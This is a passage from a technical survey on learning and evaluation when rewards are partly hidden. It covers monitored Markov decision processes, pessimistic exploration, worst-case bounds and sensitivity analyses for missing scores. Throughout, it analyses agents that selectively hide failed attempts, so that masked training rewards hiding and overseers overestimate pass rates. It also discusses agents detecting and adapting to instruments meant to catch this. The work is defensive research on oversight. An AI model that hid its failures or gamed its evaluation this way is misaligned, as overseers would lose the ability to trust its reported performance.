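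Ignoring unseen rewards by skipping the update whenever $\bot$ appears failed differently. The agent always asked to be watched and took the penalty for asking. In a version where a button switches the monitor on and off, the agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because it had never updated its estimates for those states. Masking in group-relative training can have the opposite effect and make hiding attractive. When updates are skipped, an unwatched action keeps its initial value, so the effect depends on that value.

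A reward model was the method that worked in all three versions of the grid. The agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average when it sees $\bot$. After it has been watched on a penalty cell once, it also avoids that cell when it isn't being watched. An agent that could always see its rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

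### A guarantee that fails when hiding depends on the reward

Parisi and colleagues also give a proof that the reward model finds an optimal policy in any finite problem that meets three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of states from every other. It must keep seeing a reward for every action in every environment state if it explores without limit. The monitor must be truthful.

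The second condition is positivity over cases. It doesn't restrict how the chance of observing a reward depends on the reward's value. The monitor function takes the reward as an input, so it may hide bad rewards more often than good ones. The proof assumes that the average of the observed rewards converges to the true average, but this fails if the monitor hides rewards based on their value.

The guarantee can fail even when all three conditions hold. Suppose action A always earns 0.7, while action B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the monitor hides every zero. The agent's running average for B converges to 1, but B's true average is 0.6, so the agent settles on the worse action. If B instead always earned 1 and the monitor hid that reward at random 40% of the time, the agent would see exactly the same things, and B would be the right choice. No algorithm can choose correctly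 in both cases, so the guarantee needs a further assumption, such as that rewards are missing at random given the state and action.

Kazemipour and colleagues make such an assumption in their later work. For each state and action, the rewards that the monitor shows must average to the true mean. Hiding rewards according to their value does no harm if the reward is fixed for each state and action, because one observation is enough to learn it. One of their test monitors hides half of all non-zero rewards and never hides a zero. This would badly distort the average if rewards for the same state and action varied, but it can't when they are identical. Language models are a harder case because the same model can pass or fail on the same prompt, so we can't tell from a few visible passes how often it fails.

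### The chest, the gold and the snake

Sometimes the agent can never see a particular reward, whatever it does. Two problems are indistinguishable if they differ only in their environment rewards and every policy produces the same observations, with the same probabilities, in both. A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it, and unsolvable otherwise. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal in at least one problem indistinguishable from it, as when the monitor never shows any reward.

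Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go in three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees the result of going left. Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the chest 1, as in one of their test environments. If left leads to the chest, going left is best; otherwise, going up is best. No policy is optimal in both cases, so the problem is unsolvable. It isn't hopeless, though, because going up is better than going right in both cases.

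A problem with an unseen reward can still be solvable in this sense. If everything that could lie to the left were worth less than the gold, going up would be optimal. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter standard and call a problem unsolvable if it has any reward that the agent can never see.

For unsolvable problems they adopt a minimax objective, which the original framework had proposed. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

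$$\pi_\downarrow\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M'\in[M]}V^{\pi}_{M'},$$

where $[M]$ is the set of problems indistinguishable from the real one and $V^\pi_{M'}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in problem $M'$. In practice this means giving every reward that can never be seen its lowest possible value. Left then counts as −10, and the agent goes up. In a solvable problem where every reward is observable, the set contains only the real problem, and the minimax policy is simply the optimal one.

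### Optimism, pessimism and a drive to observe

An agent doesn't know in advance which rewards it will never see. Agents usually explore optimistically, which means they treat little-tried actions as better than the results so far suggest, try them, and drop the ones that turn out to give low rewards. With hidden rewards, this can fail in two ways. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, whose values become visible only after the agent presses a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button. An optimistic agent can also keep repeating an action whose reward it can never see, because no observed reward lowers its estimate of that action.

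The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues deals with these problems by alternating between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, it values the environment reward of each state and action as

$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}\bar r+\beta/\sqrt{N} & \text{if } N>0,\\[2pt] r_{\min} & \text{if } N=0,\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has seen that reward, $\bar r$ is the average of what it saw, and $\beta$ sets the size of the optimistic bonus. (It adds similar bonuses for the monitor's rewards and for the way states change.) A reward it has never seen gets the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$.

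On its own, this would make the agent give up too early on rewards that are merely hard to see. To prevent that, the algorithm includes "observe" episodes, in which it ignores the task and gives the agent a bonus for going where it might see a new reward. After $n$ failed attempts to see one, most of the bonus is the highest chance of success still consistent with those failures, which is $1-e^{-b/n}$ for a constant $b$. With $b=5$, this chance falls from 63% after 5 attempts to about 10% after 50 and 1% after 500. Observe episodes also become rarer. Under the schedule in the published experiments, they make up roughly 1,850 of the first 10,000 episodes and 2,770 of the first million.

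### Benchmarks and the sample bound

The new algorithm did better than the one from *Beyond Optimism*, the strongest available at the time, on 43 of 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well on the other five. Every reward in all 48 is eventually observable, so these results are evidence that the algorithm explores efficiently but don't test its pessimism.

The evidence for pessimism comes mainly from a grid called Bottleneck, in which some cells carry a reward of −10 that the agent never sees. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the chest, even when a switched-on monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The older algorithm kept visiting the −10 cells because it never revised its random initial guesses about their value. The comparison is a little unfair, since the older algorithm was designed for settings where every reward is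 observable, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting it with pessimistic guesses fixes the problem in the long run.

Removing parts of the new algorithm gave cleaner evidence. Without pessimism, the agent kept visiting the unobservable cells. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it succeeded when the monitor was reliable and failed when the monitor's reliability was 5%. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor works cut the number of steps it needed by about 30% in the 5% version.

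The paper also proves a bound on how long learning takes. With high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that number is at most

$$\frac{n_s\,n_a\,H}{\rho\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^3},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in the experiments, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion, so nobody should use the bound to plan a training run. Its dependence on $\rho$ is more informative. Going from rewards that are always visible to rewards visible 5% of the time multiplies the bound by 20, and a separate proof for bandits shows that no algorithm can avoid a factor of $1/\rho$.

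The bound grows as $\rho$ approaches zero. If an action's reward is visible only once in a million tries, the bound is a million times larger than if the reward were always visible. Oddly, an action whose reward is never visible has no effect on $\rho$, but the agent then aims only for the policy with the best worst case, which may perform far worse than the best policy.

### What pessimism costs

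If the chest is on the left, an agent that always goes up loses 0.9 every time and never finds out. Whether going up is still sensible depends on how bad the other possible outcome on the left is. If the overseer thinks the chest is there with probability $q$, going left is worth $q-10(1-q)$ on average, which exceeds the gold's 0.1 only when $q$ is above about 92%. Most people would go up. But if the worst outcome on the left were an empty room worth 0, going left would be better on average whenever $q$ exceeded 10%, yet the minimax agent would still go up.

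Pass/fail training is closer to the empty room example. The lowest reward is zero, for a failure, so a pessimistic rule gives zero to any answer that nobody can score. If a length cap exists only to save compute, giving zero to answers it cuts off trains the model to avoid long solutions that would have been correct, much as pessimism steers the agent away from the chest.

This form of pessimism also does not protect against selective hiding. The algorithm gives an action the lowest value only while $N=0$, before any reward for it is visible. If an agent hides every failure, $N>0$ after its first pass. The algorithm then ignores the blanks and values the action at the average visible reward, which is 1. So the method protects against failures of positivity over cases but not over values. An overseer could instead count each blank as a failure, which gives a worst-case bound on the pass rate.

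### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

The methods so far use a table with a separate estimate for every state and action, so the agent can't use a reward seen in one room to predict rewards in the next. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network that predicts rewards from what the agent sees. In the paper's simulation, a robot waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. A table for this task would need to cover more than $10^{21}$ states.

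In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable because the robot's observations cannot rule out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered both halves properly. The network predicted unseen rewards about as well as seen ones, with a squared error in the unmonitored half 1.004 times that in the monitored half.

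They then added cacti to the unmonitored half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. Cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the plants there. The ratio of the error in the unmonitored half to the error in the monitored half rose above two billion, mostly because the error in the monitored half was tiny. Predicting +1 for a true reward of −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the robot's behaviour is a better measure of how badly the prediction failed.

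To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. At each step of training the policy, they drew ten of these networks and improved the policy against the average of the worst $k$. In a test with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, the ordinary agent watered one type about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious agents, with $k=5$ and $k=1$, watered it about a fifth as often. They watered familiar plants 16–30% more often than the ordinary agent did, so caution didn't make them passive.

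Using the lowest of the 500 networks' predictions is less pessimistic than assigning the lowest reward to everything unseen, but it helps only where the networks disagree. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the lowest one doesn't reveal the error. The networks are also trained only on visible rewards. If an agent hides its failures, the training data contains only passes, and nothing in it would lead a network to predict a failure. Generalising from visible rewards therefore helps more with unmonitored places than with selectively hidden results.

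### When feedback separates the actions

Monitored Markov decision processes grew out of partial monitoring, an older theory of repeated games in which a player earns a payoff each round but sees only some signal related to it. In 2014, Bartók, Foster and colleagues classified the finite games of this kind by how fast regret must grow over $T$ rounds. The rate depends on whether the signals let the player estimate the difference in payoff between competing actions. The player can sometimes do this without learning either payoff exactly, just as an overseer can rank two policies without knowing the exact pass rate of each.

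| Class | What the signals allow | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best, so no signal is necessary | None |
| Easy | Playing the competing actions reveals the difference between them | About $\sqrt T$ |
| Hard | Only some other, inferior action reveals it | About $T^{2/3}$ |
| Hopeless | No action reveals it | In proportion to $T$ |

"Hopeless" is a weaker term here than in monitored processes. The choice between gold and an invisible chest is hopeless because nothing the agent does will show whether left or up is better, though it can still rule out the snake on the right. The choice between a fixed reward of 0.7 and an action whose zeros the monitor hides is also hopeless if the agent doesn't know the hiding rule. Adding one low-reward action that always reveals the true outcome would make either game at worst hard. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants,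 regret is a million in a hopeless game and ten thousand in a hard one.

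## How far the hidden rewards could change the verdict

Counting every blank as a failure gives a policy's lowest possible pass rate, and counting every blank as a pass gives the highest. In the example record, the new policy has 600 passes, 200 failures and 200 blanks, so its true pass rate is between 60% and 80%. The old policy's 70% is in the middle of that range, so the overseer can't say that the new policy is better, even though it leads by five points among scored episodes.

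### Worst-case bounds

The same reasoning works for any reward with a known minimum $r_{\min}$ and maximum $r_{\max}$. The average reward splits into a scored part and a hidden part:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=P(O=1)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid O=1]+P(O=0)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid O=0].$$

The record supplies every term except the last, the average hidden reward, which must lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Putting in those two values gives the bounds

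$$P(O=1)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid O=1]+P(O=0)\,r_{\min}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[R]\;\le\;P(O=1)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid O=1]+P(O=0)\,r_{\max}.$$

The bounds on the mean reward have width $P(O=0)\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, which for a pass/fail reward is the share of rewards that are missing. Economists call them Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who recommends starting from them because they assume nothing about why data are missing (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, 2026). Each further assumption narrows the range but makes the conclusion less credible.

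Sampling error widens the range a little. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), which estimates how well other ways of matching reviewers to papers would have worked, fills in the lowest and then the highest possible score wherever the data cannot supply one, then adds a margin for sampling error at each end of the resulting range. The same procedure gives the new policy a 95% interval of about 57.5% to 82.1%. With ten times as many episodes, the interval would still run from 59.2% to 80.7%.

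Critics usually object that such bounds are too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954 but by 1977 thought its values too large to be useful. The objection is fair for many medical questions, because each patient takes only one of two drugs and half of the relevant outcomes are always missing. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the bounds on a drug's effect often include zero.

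An overseer can run both policies on every task, so the only missing rewards are those from unscored episodes. In the benchmark run from *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, about 2% of responses were truncated, so accuracy could be anywhere from 83.5% to 85.6%. For the stricter score on groups of six tasks, the same responses leave a wider range, from 34.9% to 44.9%.

### Training and choosing on the lower bound

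For a pass/fail reward, the lower bound equals $\mathbb{E}[OR]$, the quantity that training maximises when missing rewards score zero. More generally, an algorithm maximises the lower bound when it gives every missing result the worst possible score, which is −1 if failures earn −1. This justifies the zero score without assuming that the hidden episodes failed, because training raises the pass rate that the policy is certain to have.

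The lower bound is a cautious standard, like the minimax-optimal policies for monitored tasks, and using it can mean rejecting the better policy. It puts the new policy at 60%, below the old one's 70%, although the new policy's true pass rate could be as high as 80%. Manski favours minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. The two policies tie under this rule, because either could fall ten points short of the other. If one of the new policy's recorded failures had been a pass, the rule would pick the new policy.

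### The tipping point

Most people would not consider "every hidden episode failed" and "half of them failed" equally likely. A tipping-point analysis finds the hidden results at which the conclusion changes, and the overseer then judges whether those results are believable. The new policy has 600 passes and needs 700 to match the old one, so it falls behind if fewer than 100 of its 200 hidden episodes passed.

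That is the tipping point for the estimate. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, note that analysts may instead look for the point at which a result loses statistical significance. The new policy's lead is significant at the 5% level only if at least 140 of the hidden episodes pass. If they passed at the same rate as the scored ones, 150 would pass, only 10 more than needed.

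Analysts often restate the tipping point as a ratio of odds. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, define what they call the informative missingness odds ratio. With $\mu_1$ for the pass rate among scored episodes and $\mu_0$ for the pass rate among hidden ones, it is

$$\delta=\frac{\mu_0/(1-\mu_0)}{\mu_1/(1-\mu_1)}.$$

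A $\delta$ of 1 means that hidden episodes pass at the same rate as scored ones, 0 means that they all fail, and infinity means that they all pass. The scored episodes have odds of passing of 3 to 1 (600 passes to 200 failures). The new policy loses its lead if the hidden episodes' odds fall below 1 to 1, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of one third. For the low-confidence hider, which passes a fifth of its hidden episodes, $\delta$ is one twelfth.

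### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model describes scored and hidden cases separately and links the two with a shift. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) writes the link as

$$g(\mu_0)=g(\mu_1)+\Delta,\qquad \mu=\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\,\mu_0,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases with a recorded outcome, $\mu$ is the overall average and $g$ sets the scale of the shift. For pass/fail outcomes, $g$ is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps $\mu_0$ between 0 and 1. The shift $\Delta$ is then the logarithm of $\delta$, and the tipping point is $\Delta=-\log 3$, or about −1.1. For a graded reward, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, $g$ can leave the average unchanged, and $\Delta$ is then a plain difference in score. If the scored programs averaged 0.75 and a fifth of the scores were missing, the average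 would drop to 0.70 at $\Delta=-0.25$.

The shift can also be applied separately to each kind of task, which makes a large difference in the example. With the split described earlier, 20 of the blanks are on easy tasks, where 90% of scored episodes pass, and 180 are on hard tasks, where 52.5% pass. The table gives the new policy's overall pass rate under both approaches.

| Odds ratio $\delta$ | One ratio for the whole record | The same ratio within easy and hard tasks |
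|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.1% | 74.3% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| 1/2 | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| 1/3 | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| 1/12 | 64.0% | 62.4% |

When episodes are compared within task types, the new policy loses its lead at a ratio of about 0.77 instead of 0.33. It still needs 100 hidden passes. The ratio changes because the task-type labels already explain much of the gap between hidden and scored episodes, and the ratio now measures only the rest. An overseer who ignored the labels would think the result could withstand a threefold difference in odds, when a difference of about a quarter is enough to overturn it.

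If both policies had missing rewards, the overseer would have to vary two shifts at once, as trials do in two-way tipping-point analyses. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes such analyses for the evoke and evoke+ trials.

### The same number from the engineer's side

Few engineers have an opinion about the odds of passing among crashed episodes, but they may know how much more often bad code crashes the server. A selection model starts from that side and describes how the chance of a missing value depends on the value:

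$$\log\frac{P(O=0\mid R)}{P(O=1\mid R)}=h+\alpha R.$$

*Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions* gives both versions of the odds ratio and warns that their interpretations differ. For a pass/fail reward with no other variables, the two are equal, because the odds ratio of a two-by-two table is the same whether read by rows or by columns. At the tipping point, 100 of 700 passes and 100 of 300 failures are hidden. The odds of a missing score are 1 to 6 for a pass and 1 to 2 for a failure, which again gives an odds ratio of one third. So the overseer can ask the engineers whether one failure in three could plausibly go missing when only one pass in seven does.

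Both models use a single number for every case. A marginal sensitivity model only limits how strongly the result can affect recording, and allows any pattern within the limit:

$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{P(O=1\mid X,R)\,/\,P(O=0\mid X,R)}{P(O=1\mid X)\,/\,P(O=0\mid X)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda=1$, rewards are missing at random. If $\Lambda=2$, learning whether an episode passed could at most double or halve the odds, given the log, that it has a score. Ma and colleagues cite Rosenbaum (1987) and Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2019) for similar restrictions in causal inference.

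The limit translates directly into bounds on the inverse-probability weights. If $X$ contains nothing useful, each scored episode in the example has a weight of 1.25. With $\Lambda=2$, the weights can range from 1.125 to 1.5, as long as they still add up to 1,000 episodes. The pass rate is lowest when each failure has a weight of 1.5. The 200 scored failures then stand for 300, leaving 700 passes, or 70%. The highest possible rate is 77.5%. The new policy therefore keeps its lead for any $\Lambda$ below 2. This is the same tipping point as before on a different scale, because $\Lambda$ compares failures with all episodes, while $\delta$ compares passes with failures.

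Both odds-based models give misleading results when an agent hides every failure. In the earlier record of 60 passes and 40 blanks, the scored episodes have infinite odds of passing, and multiplying those odds by any positive $\delta$ leaves them infinite. The estimated pass rate is therefore 100% for every finite $\Delta$ or $\Lambda$, which looks perfectly robust. The worst-case bounds correctly give 60% to 100%. Before trusting an odds-based analysis, an overseer should look for types of task with many blanks and no recorded failures.

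### How trials choose a plausible range

The data can't show which values of these parameters are realistic. The National Research Council says that only substantive knowledge about the study can justify them. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to use such knowledge.

Expert opinion is the most direct way to choose a plausible range. Higgins and colleagues call the all-pass and all-fail extremes "rather unlikely" and suggest a range of odds ratios based on the views of specialists. As an illustration, they applied a range of one half to 2 to 17 trials of haloperidol, a schizophrenia drug. Patients on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on placebo, and this figure stayed between 1.41 and 1.76 across the range. *Development of a practical approach to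 expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* (Mason, Gomes and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to collect such opinions and applies it to the IMPROVE trial. A quicker method, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, is to calculate the tipping point and ask experts only whether they find it plausible.

Recorded differences can also help in judging how large an unrecorded difference might be. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a paper on patients' own reports of their health, gives a simulated example in which the result reverses if non-responders in the treated group did 7.2 points worse than predicted. Recorded variables accounted for a difference of 4–6 points between responders and non-responders, so an unrecorded difference of 7.2 points was borderline plausible.

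The same comparison is discouraging in the agent example. From the task labels alone, an analyst would expect 56% of hidden episodes to pass, compared with 75% of scored ones, an odds ratio of 0.43. If something missing from the log, such as the agent's confidence, had an equally strong effect on top of the labels, the odds ratio within task types would be far below the tipping point of 0.77. Such an effect is plausible, because probes of a model's internal activity have predicted its success better than features of the question did.

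Knowing why outcomes are missing can narrow the range further. Rubinstein and colleagues consider studies in which only some missing outcomes are informative. If server faults are unrelated to the result, the earlier split of 120 faults and 80 quits narrows the bounds from 60–80% to 69–77%. The new policy then keeps its lead if at least 10 of the 80 abandoned episodes would have passed. If the split is unknown, the new policy still keeps its lead as long as no more than a third of the missing outcomes are informative. All of this depends on the rule that attributes crashes to the server or the agent.

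Even experienced reviewers can disagree about what is plausible. In CodeBreaK 200, a trial of the lung-cancer drug sotorasib, 13% of patients assigned to the older drug never took it, compared with 1.2% of those assigned to sotorasib. The US Food and Drug Administration found that sotorasib's benefit would no longer be statistically significant if early dropouts in the older-drug group had a 55% lower risk of progression or death than the standard analysis assumed. The manufacturer said the agency's assumptions were too favourable to the older drug. Oodally and colleagues reconstructed the data and found the same tipping point. They thought such a low risk unlikely, because these dropouts would have had to do better than patients on sotorasib. But the resulting shift in the survival curve was modest, which suggested to them that the trial's result was fragile.

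Oodally and colleagues recommend setting the rules for choosing a range before seeing the results. An overseer could easily do the same, and it would prevent anyone from choosing a range because it saves a favoured policy.

### When training can move the parameter

With masking, training favours hiding the attempts that an agent expects to fail, so $\delta$ can fall towards zero as it continues. In a drug trial, patients drop out for their own reasons, and nothing adjusts their behaviour after each analysis to make the drug look better.

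A range that was right for an early checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) can therefore be wrong for a later one. Suppose engineers recover the hidden outcomes of an early version, find an odds ratio of 0.8 and adopt a cautious range of 0.5 to 2. Later, training produces the low-confidence hider, with the example record and a ratio of 1/12. If the engineers still use their old range, their analysis of the whole record gives a pass rate of 72–77%, but the true rate is 64%. Their expertise has the same limitation, because they learned what crashed episodes look like from earlier policies.

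Using a plausible value for hidden rewards as a training score makes the problem worse. At $\delta=1/2$, hidden episodes in the example pass 60% of the time, so an engineer might score each hidden episode as 0.6. The agent then gains by hiding any attempt it expects to score lower, as in the disclosure models, so the hidden attempts will average less than 0.6. Even if the adjusted figure isn't used for training, an overseer who uses it to choose the best of 50 checkpoints will tend to pick one whose hidden episodes are worse than assumed.

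Some missing rewards don't have these problems. If a power failure wipes scores at random, no policy can make the losses more selective. If missing rewards have always scored zero, training has not favoured hiding results. In both cases a range for the missing rewards based on past experience may be reasonable, but someone still has to check that the agent has no other reason to leave its results unscored, for example because an overseer judges it only on recorded episodes.

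### Keep the missing share small and log it

Worst-case bounds avoid the problem because they need no range for $\delta$. As long as the recorded scores are true, the new policy's pass rate is at least 60%, however selectively the agent hides its failures. The width of the bounds depends only on the share of rewards that are missing, which an engineer can read from the log after every update, whereas $\delta$ is never observed. If training makes the agent hide more, the bounds widen, and a plot of them will show the change.

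This suggests a practical remedy, which is to make the missing share so small that the hidden results can't matter. If the scored episodes of a new policy pass at rate $\mu_1$ and the old policy's known rate is $\mu_{\text{old}}$, the new policy is ahead in the worst case whenever

$$P(O=0)<\frac{\mu_1-\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_1}.$$

Ignoring sampling error, the missing share has to be below 6.7% when the rates are 75% and 70%, and below 1.4% when they are 71% and 70%. Confirming small improvements therefore requires nearly complete records, and repairing the test server may help engineers more than refining their assumptions. Lowering the missing share can also change $\mu_1$, since the newly scored episodes may be worse than the rest, so the overseer should recalculate both the share and $\mu_1$.

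The remedy fails if the software deletes unscored episodes without counting them, as happened with the server faults in CANOPY.

Wang and colleagues evaluate policies from incomplete records by estimating how dropout depends on the unseen outcome and reweighting the data accordingly. This gives one corrected value with a confidence interval, which is more informative than a range if their assumptions about the dropout hold. A sensitivity analysis would vary those assumptions to see how far the corrected value moves.

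These calculations can't show whether an agent has been hiding its failures. The tipping point of 100 hidden passes depends only on the counts, so it is the same for the random hider, which passes 150 of its hidden episodes, and the low-confidence hider, which passes 40. A robust conclusion doesn't rule out hiding either. A policy with 950 passes and 50 blanks is better than the old one whatever the blanks contain, but it may still have hidden all its failures.

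## Recovering hidden rewards with selection models and substitute signals

A sensitivity analysis ends in a range because recorded rewards alone can't determine an average that includes hidden ones. An overseer can sometimes get a single estimate by adding one more variable, either an instrument or a shadow variable. An instrument changes the chance that a reward is recorded but doesn't affect the reward. A shadow variable is related to the reward but, given the reward and the other recorded data, unrelated to whether the reward is missing. Some papers confusingly call a shadow variable a "nonresponse instrument". Both approaches depend on assumptions that an agent may have reason to break.

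### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published the best-known selection model in 1979. Its textbook application is to wages. Researchers see a wage only for people who work, and people who could earn little are less likely to take a job. The same model can describe a graded reward, such as the share of tests that a program passes. It has one equation for the reward and one for recording:

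$$R=X^\top\beta+\varepsilon,\qquad O=1\ \text{ if }\ X^\top\gamma+\delta Z+u>0.$$

Here $X$ is the record, $Z$ is the instrument, and the errors $\varepsilon$ and $u$ stand for everything the analyst can't see. The errors can have a correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, episodes with unexpectedly high rewards are also unexpectedly likely to get a score. If $\rho$ is zero, rewards are missing at random.

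When the errors are jointly normal and $u$ has a standard deviation of 1, the average recorded reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid X,Z,O=1]=X^\top\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(a),\qquad \lambda(a)=\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where $a=X^\top\gamma+\delta Z$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The term with $\lambda$ is the correction. It is close to zero when almost every episode gets a score, and it grows as scores become rarer. The analyst fits the recording equation to all episodes, calculates $\lambda$ for each, and then regresses the recorded rewards on $X$ and $\lambda$. Leaving out the $\lambda$ term from the fitted equation gives the average reward for all episodes, including the hidden ones.

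Suppose engineers assign episodes at random to two test servers, and the agent can't tell which one it has. Bad programs seldom crash the sturdy server, so 95% of its episodes get a score, with an average of 0.726. On the fragile server, 65% get a score, with an average of 0.772. These shares give $\lambda$ values of 0.109 and 0.570. Plotted against $\lambda$, the line through the two averages has a slope of about 0.10, which estimates $\rho\sigma$. At $\lambda=0$, where every episode would have a score, the line gives an average of 0.715, so both recorded averages were too high, the fragile server's more so.

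Without the instrument, $\lambda$ depends on $X$ alone. It is nearly linear over much of its range, so the regression can separate it from $X^\top\beta$ only through a slight curvature that comes from assuming normal errors. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, warn that structural models such as Heckman's may be misspecified. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) notes that even a parametric model of the missingness does not guarantee identification.

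### Instruments in a training run

Random grader shortages fail as an instrument for detecting hidden rewards in a training run, although they seem ideal because they change which episodes get a score without changing the reward. They remove good and bad scores equally, so the average recorded reward is the same whether graders are plentiful or scarce. The coefficient on $\lambda$ is therefore zero, and the analyst wrongly concludes that nobody is hiding anything. This happens because Heckman's recording equation combines the instrument and the agent's behaviour in one sum, whereas here they are two separate causes of missing scores.

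A useful instrument therefore has to make it easier or harder for the agent to hide the reward. The model suits an agent that hides the reward whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off. Here $u$ is the confidence, and the instrument moves the cut-off. Engineers could randomly vary the memory on the test server, the number of automatic retries after a crash, or the length cap.

Each of these fails if the agent can detect the setting and work differently. An agent that notices a low memory limit may write simpler code, which changes the reward as well as whether it is recorded. Training can also teach a policy to adapt to a fixed length cap, as happened in *PAEC*. Drawing a new cap for each episode and keeping it out of the prompt avoids this within a batch, because the text up to the lower cap then has the same distribution under both caps. The estimate still applies only to the policy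 that produced the batch, since the next update can change $\rho$.

### A bug report as a shadow variable

An overseer can look for later evidence of the result instead of changing what gets recorded. Suppose users of the new policy's programs can file bug reports, and every episode in the example record has a user, whether or not the episode was scored.

| Episodes | Number | Followed by a bug report | Share |
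|---|---|---|---|
| Scored passes | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Scored failures | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Hidden | 200 | 100 | 50% |

If reports follow hidden passes and hidden failures at the same rates as scored ones, the share $q$ of hidden episodes that passed must satisfy

$$0.1\,q+0.6\,(1-q)=0.5,$$

so $q=0.2$. The hidden episodes contain 40 passes, and the policy's true pass rate is 64%. This is the low-confidence hider, which the original record could not distinguish from the hard-task hider.

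The standard error of $q$ is about nine points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 75 hidden passes, all below the 100 the new policy needs to match the old one. A yes/no signal is enough here because the reward is also yes/no. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a binary shadow variable does not identify the distribution of a continuous outcome, such as a graded score.

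Wang and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers did not return their assessments, possibly because of what they thought of the child. Parents filled in a separate report, which was related to the teacher's view but unlikely to affect whether the teacher replied. An agent's bug reports resemble the parents' reports only if the agent has no influence over them.

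### Two ways to use the signal

When recording depends on the reward, the record alone can't supply the weights for inverse-probability weighting. Wang and colleagues find them with a shadow variable, by requiring that the weighted scored cases reproduce the totals for all cases at each value of the shadow variable. With a weight $w_1$ for each pass and $w_0$ for each failure, the 280 episodes with reports and the 720 without give

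$$60w_1+120w_0=280,\qquad 540w_1+80w_0=720.$$

The solution is $w_1=1.067$ and $w_0=1.8$. The 600 scored passes then count as 640, and again the pass rate is 64%.

Wei and colleagues avoid weights. They look for a bridge function $b$, which assigns a number to each value of the shadow variable so that the numbers average to the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b(F)\mid R,X\,]=R.$$

For the bug report $F$, this gives one equation for passes and one for failures:

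$$0.9\,b_{\text{none}}+0.1\,b_{\text{report}}=1,\qquad 0.4\,b_{\text{none}}+0.6\,b_{\text{report}}=0.$$

The solution is $b_{\text{none}}=1.2$ and $b_{\text{report}}=-0.8$. Neither value is a possible reward or a sensible guess about a single episode. But half of the hidden episodes have a report, so the average of these values over the hidden episodes is $0.5\times1.2-0.5\times0.8=0.2$, as before. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how likely the agent was to hide a reward, or divide by a small probability.

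### Weighting patients who leave early

Both papers concern off-policy evaluation, estimating how well one policy would do from data collected under another. Wang and colleagues allow a patient's chance of leaving for good to depend on the next reward and state, which are unobserved if the patient leaves. Their shadow variable must be related to the next reward and state among patients who stay. It must also be independent of leaving, given the current state and action and the next reward and state. They further assume that every patient has some chance of staying and that the formula for leaving has the right form.

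In the simulation described earlier, weighting reduced the average error from about 0.6 to 0.023 or less. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 93–98% of runs with weighting, compared with as few as 82% without it. One part of the state was a valid shadow variable by design, because the dropout formula did not include it.

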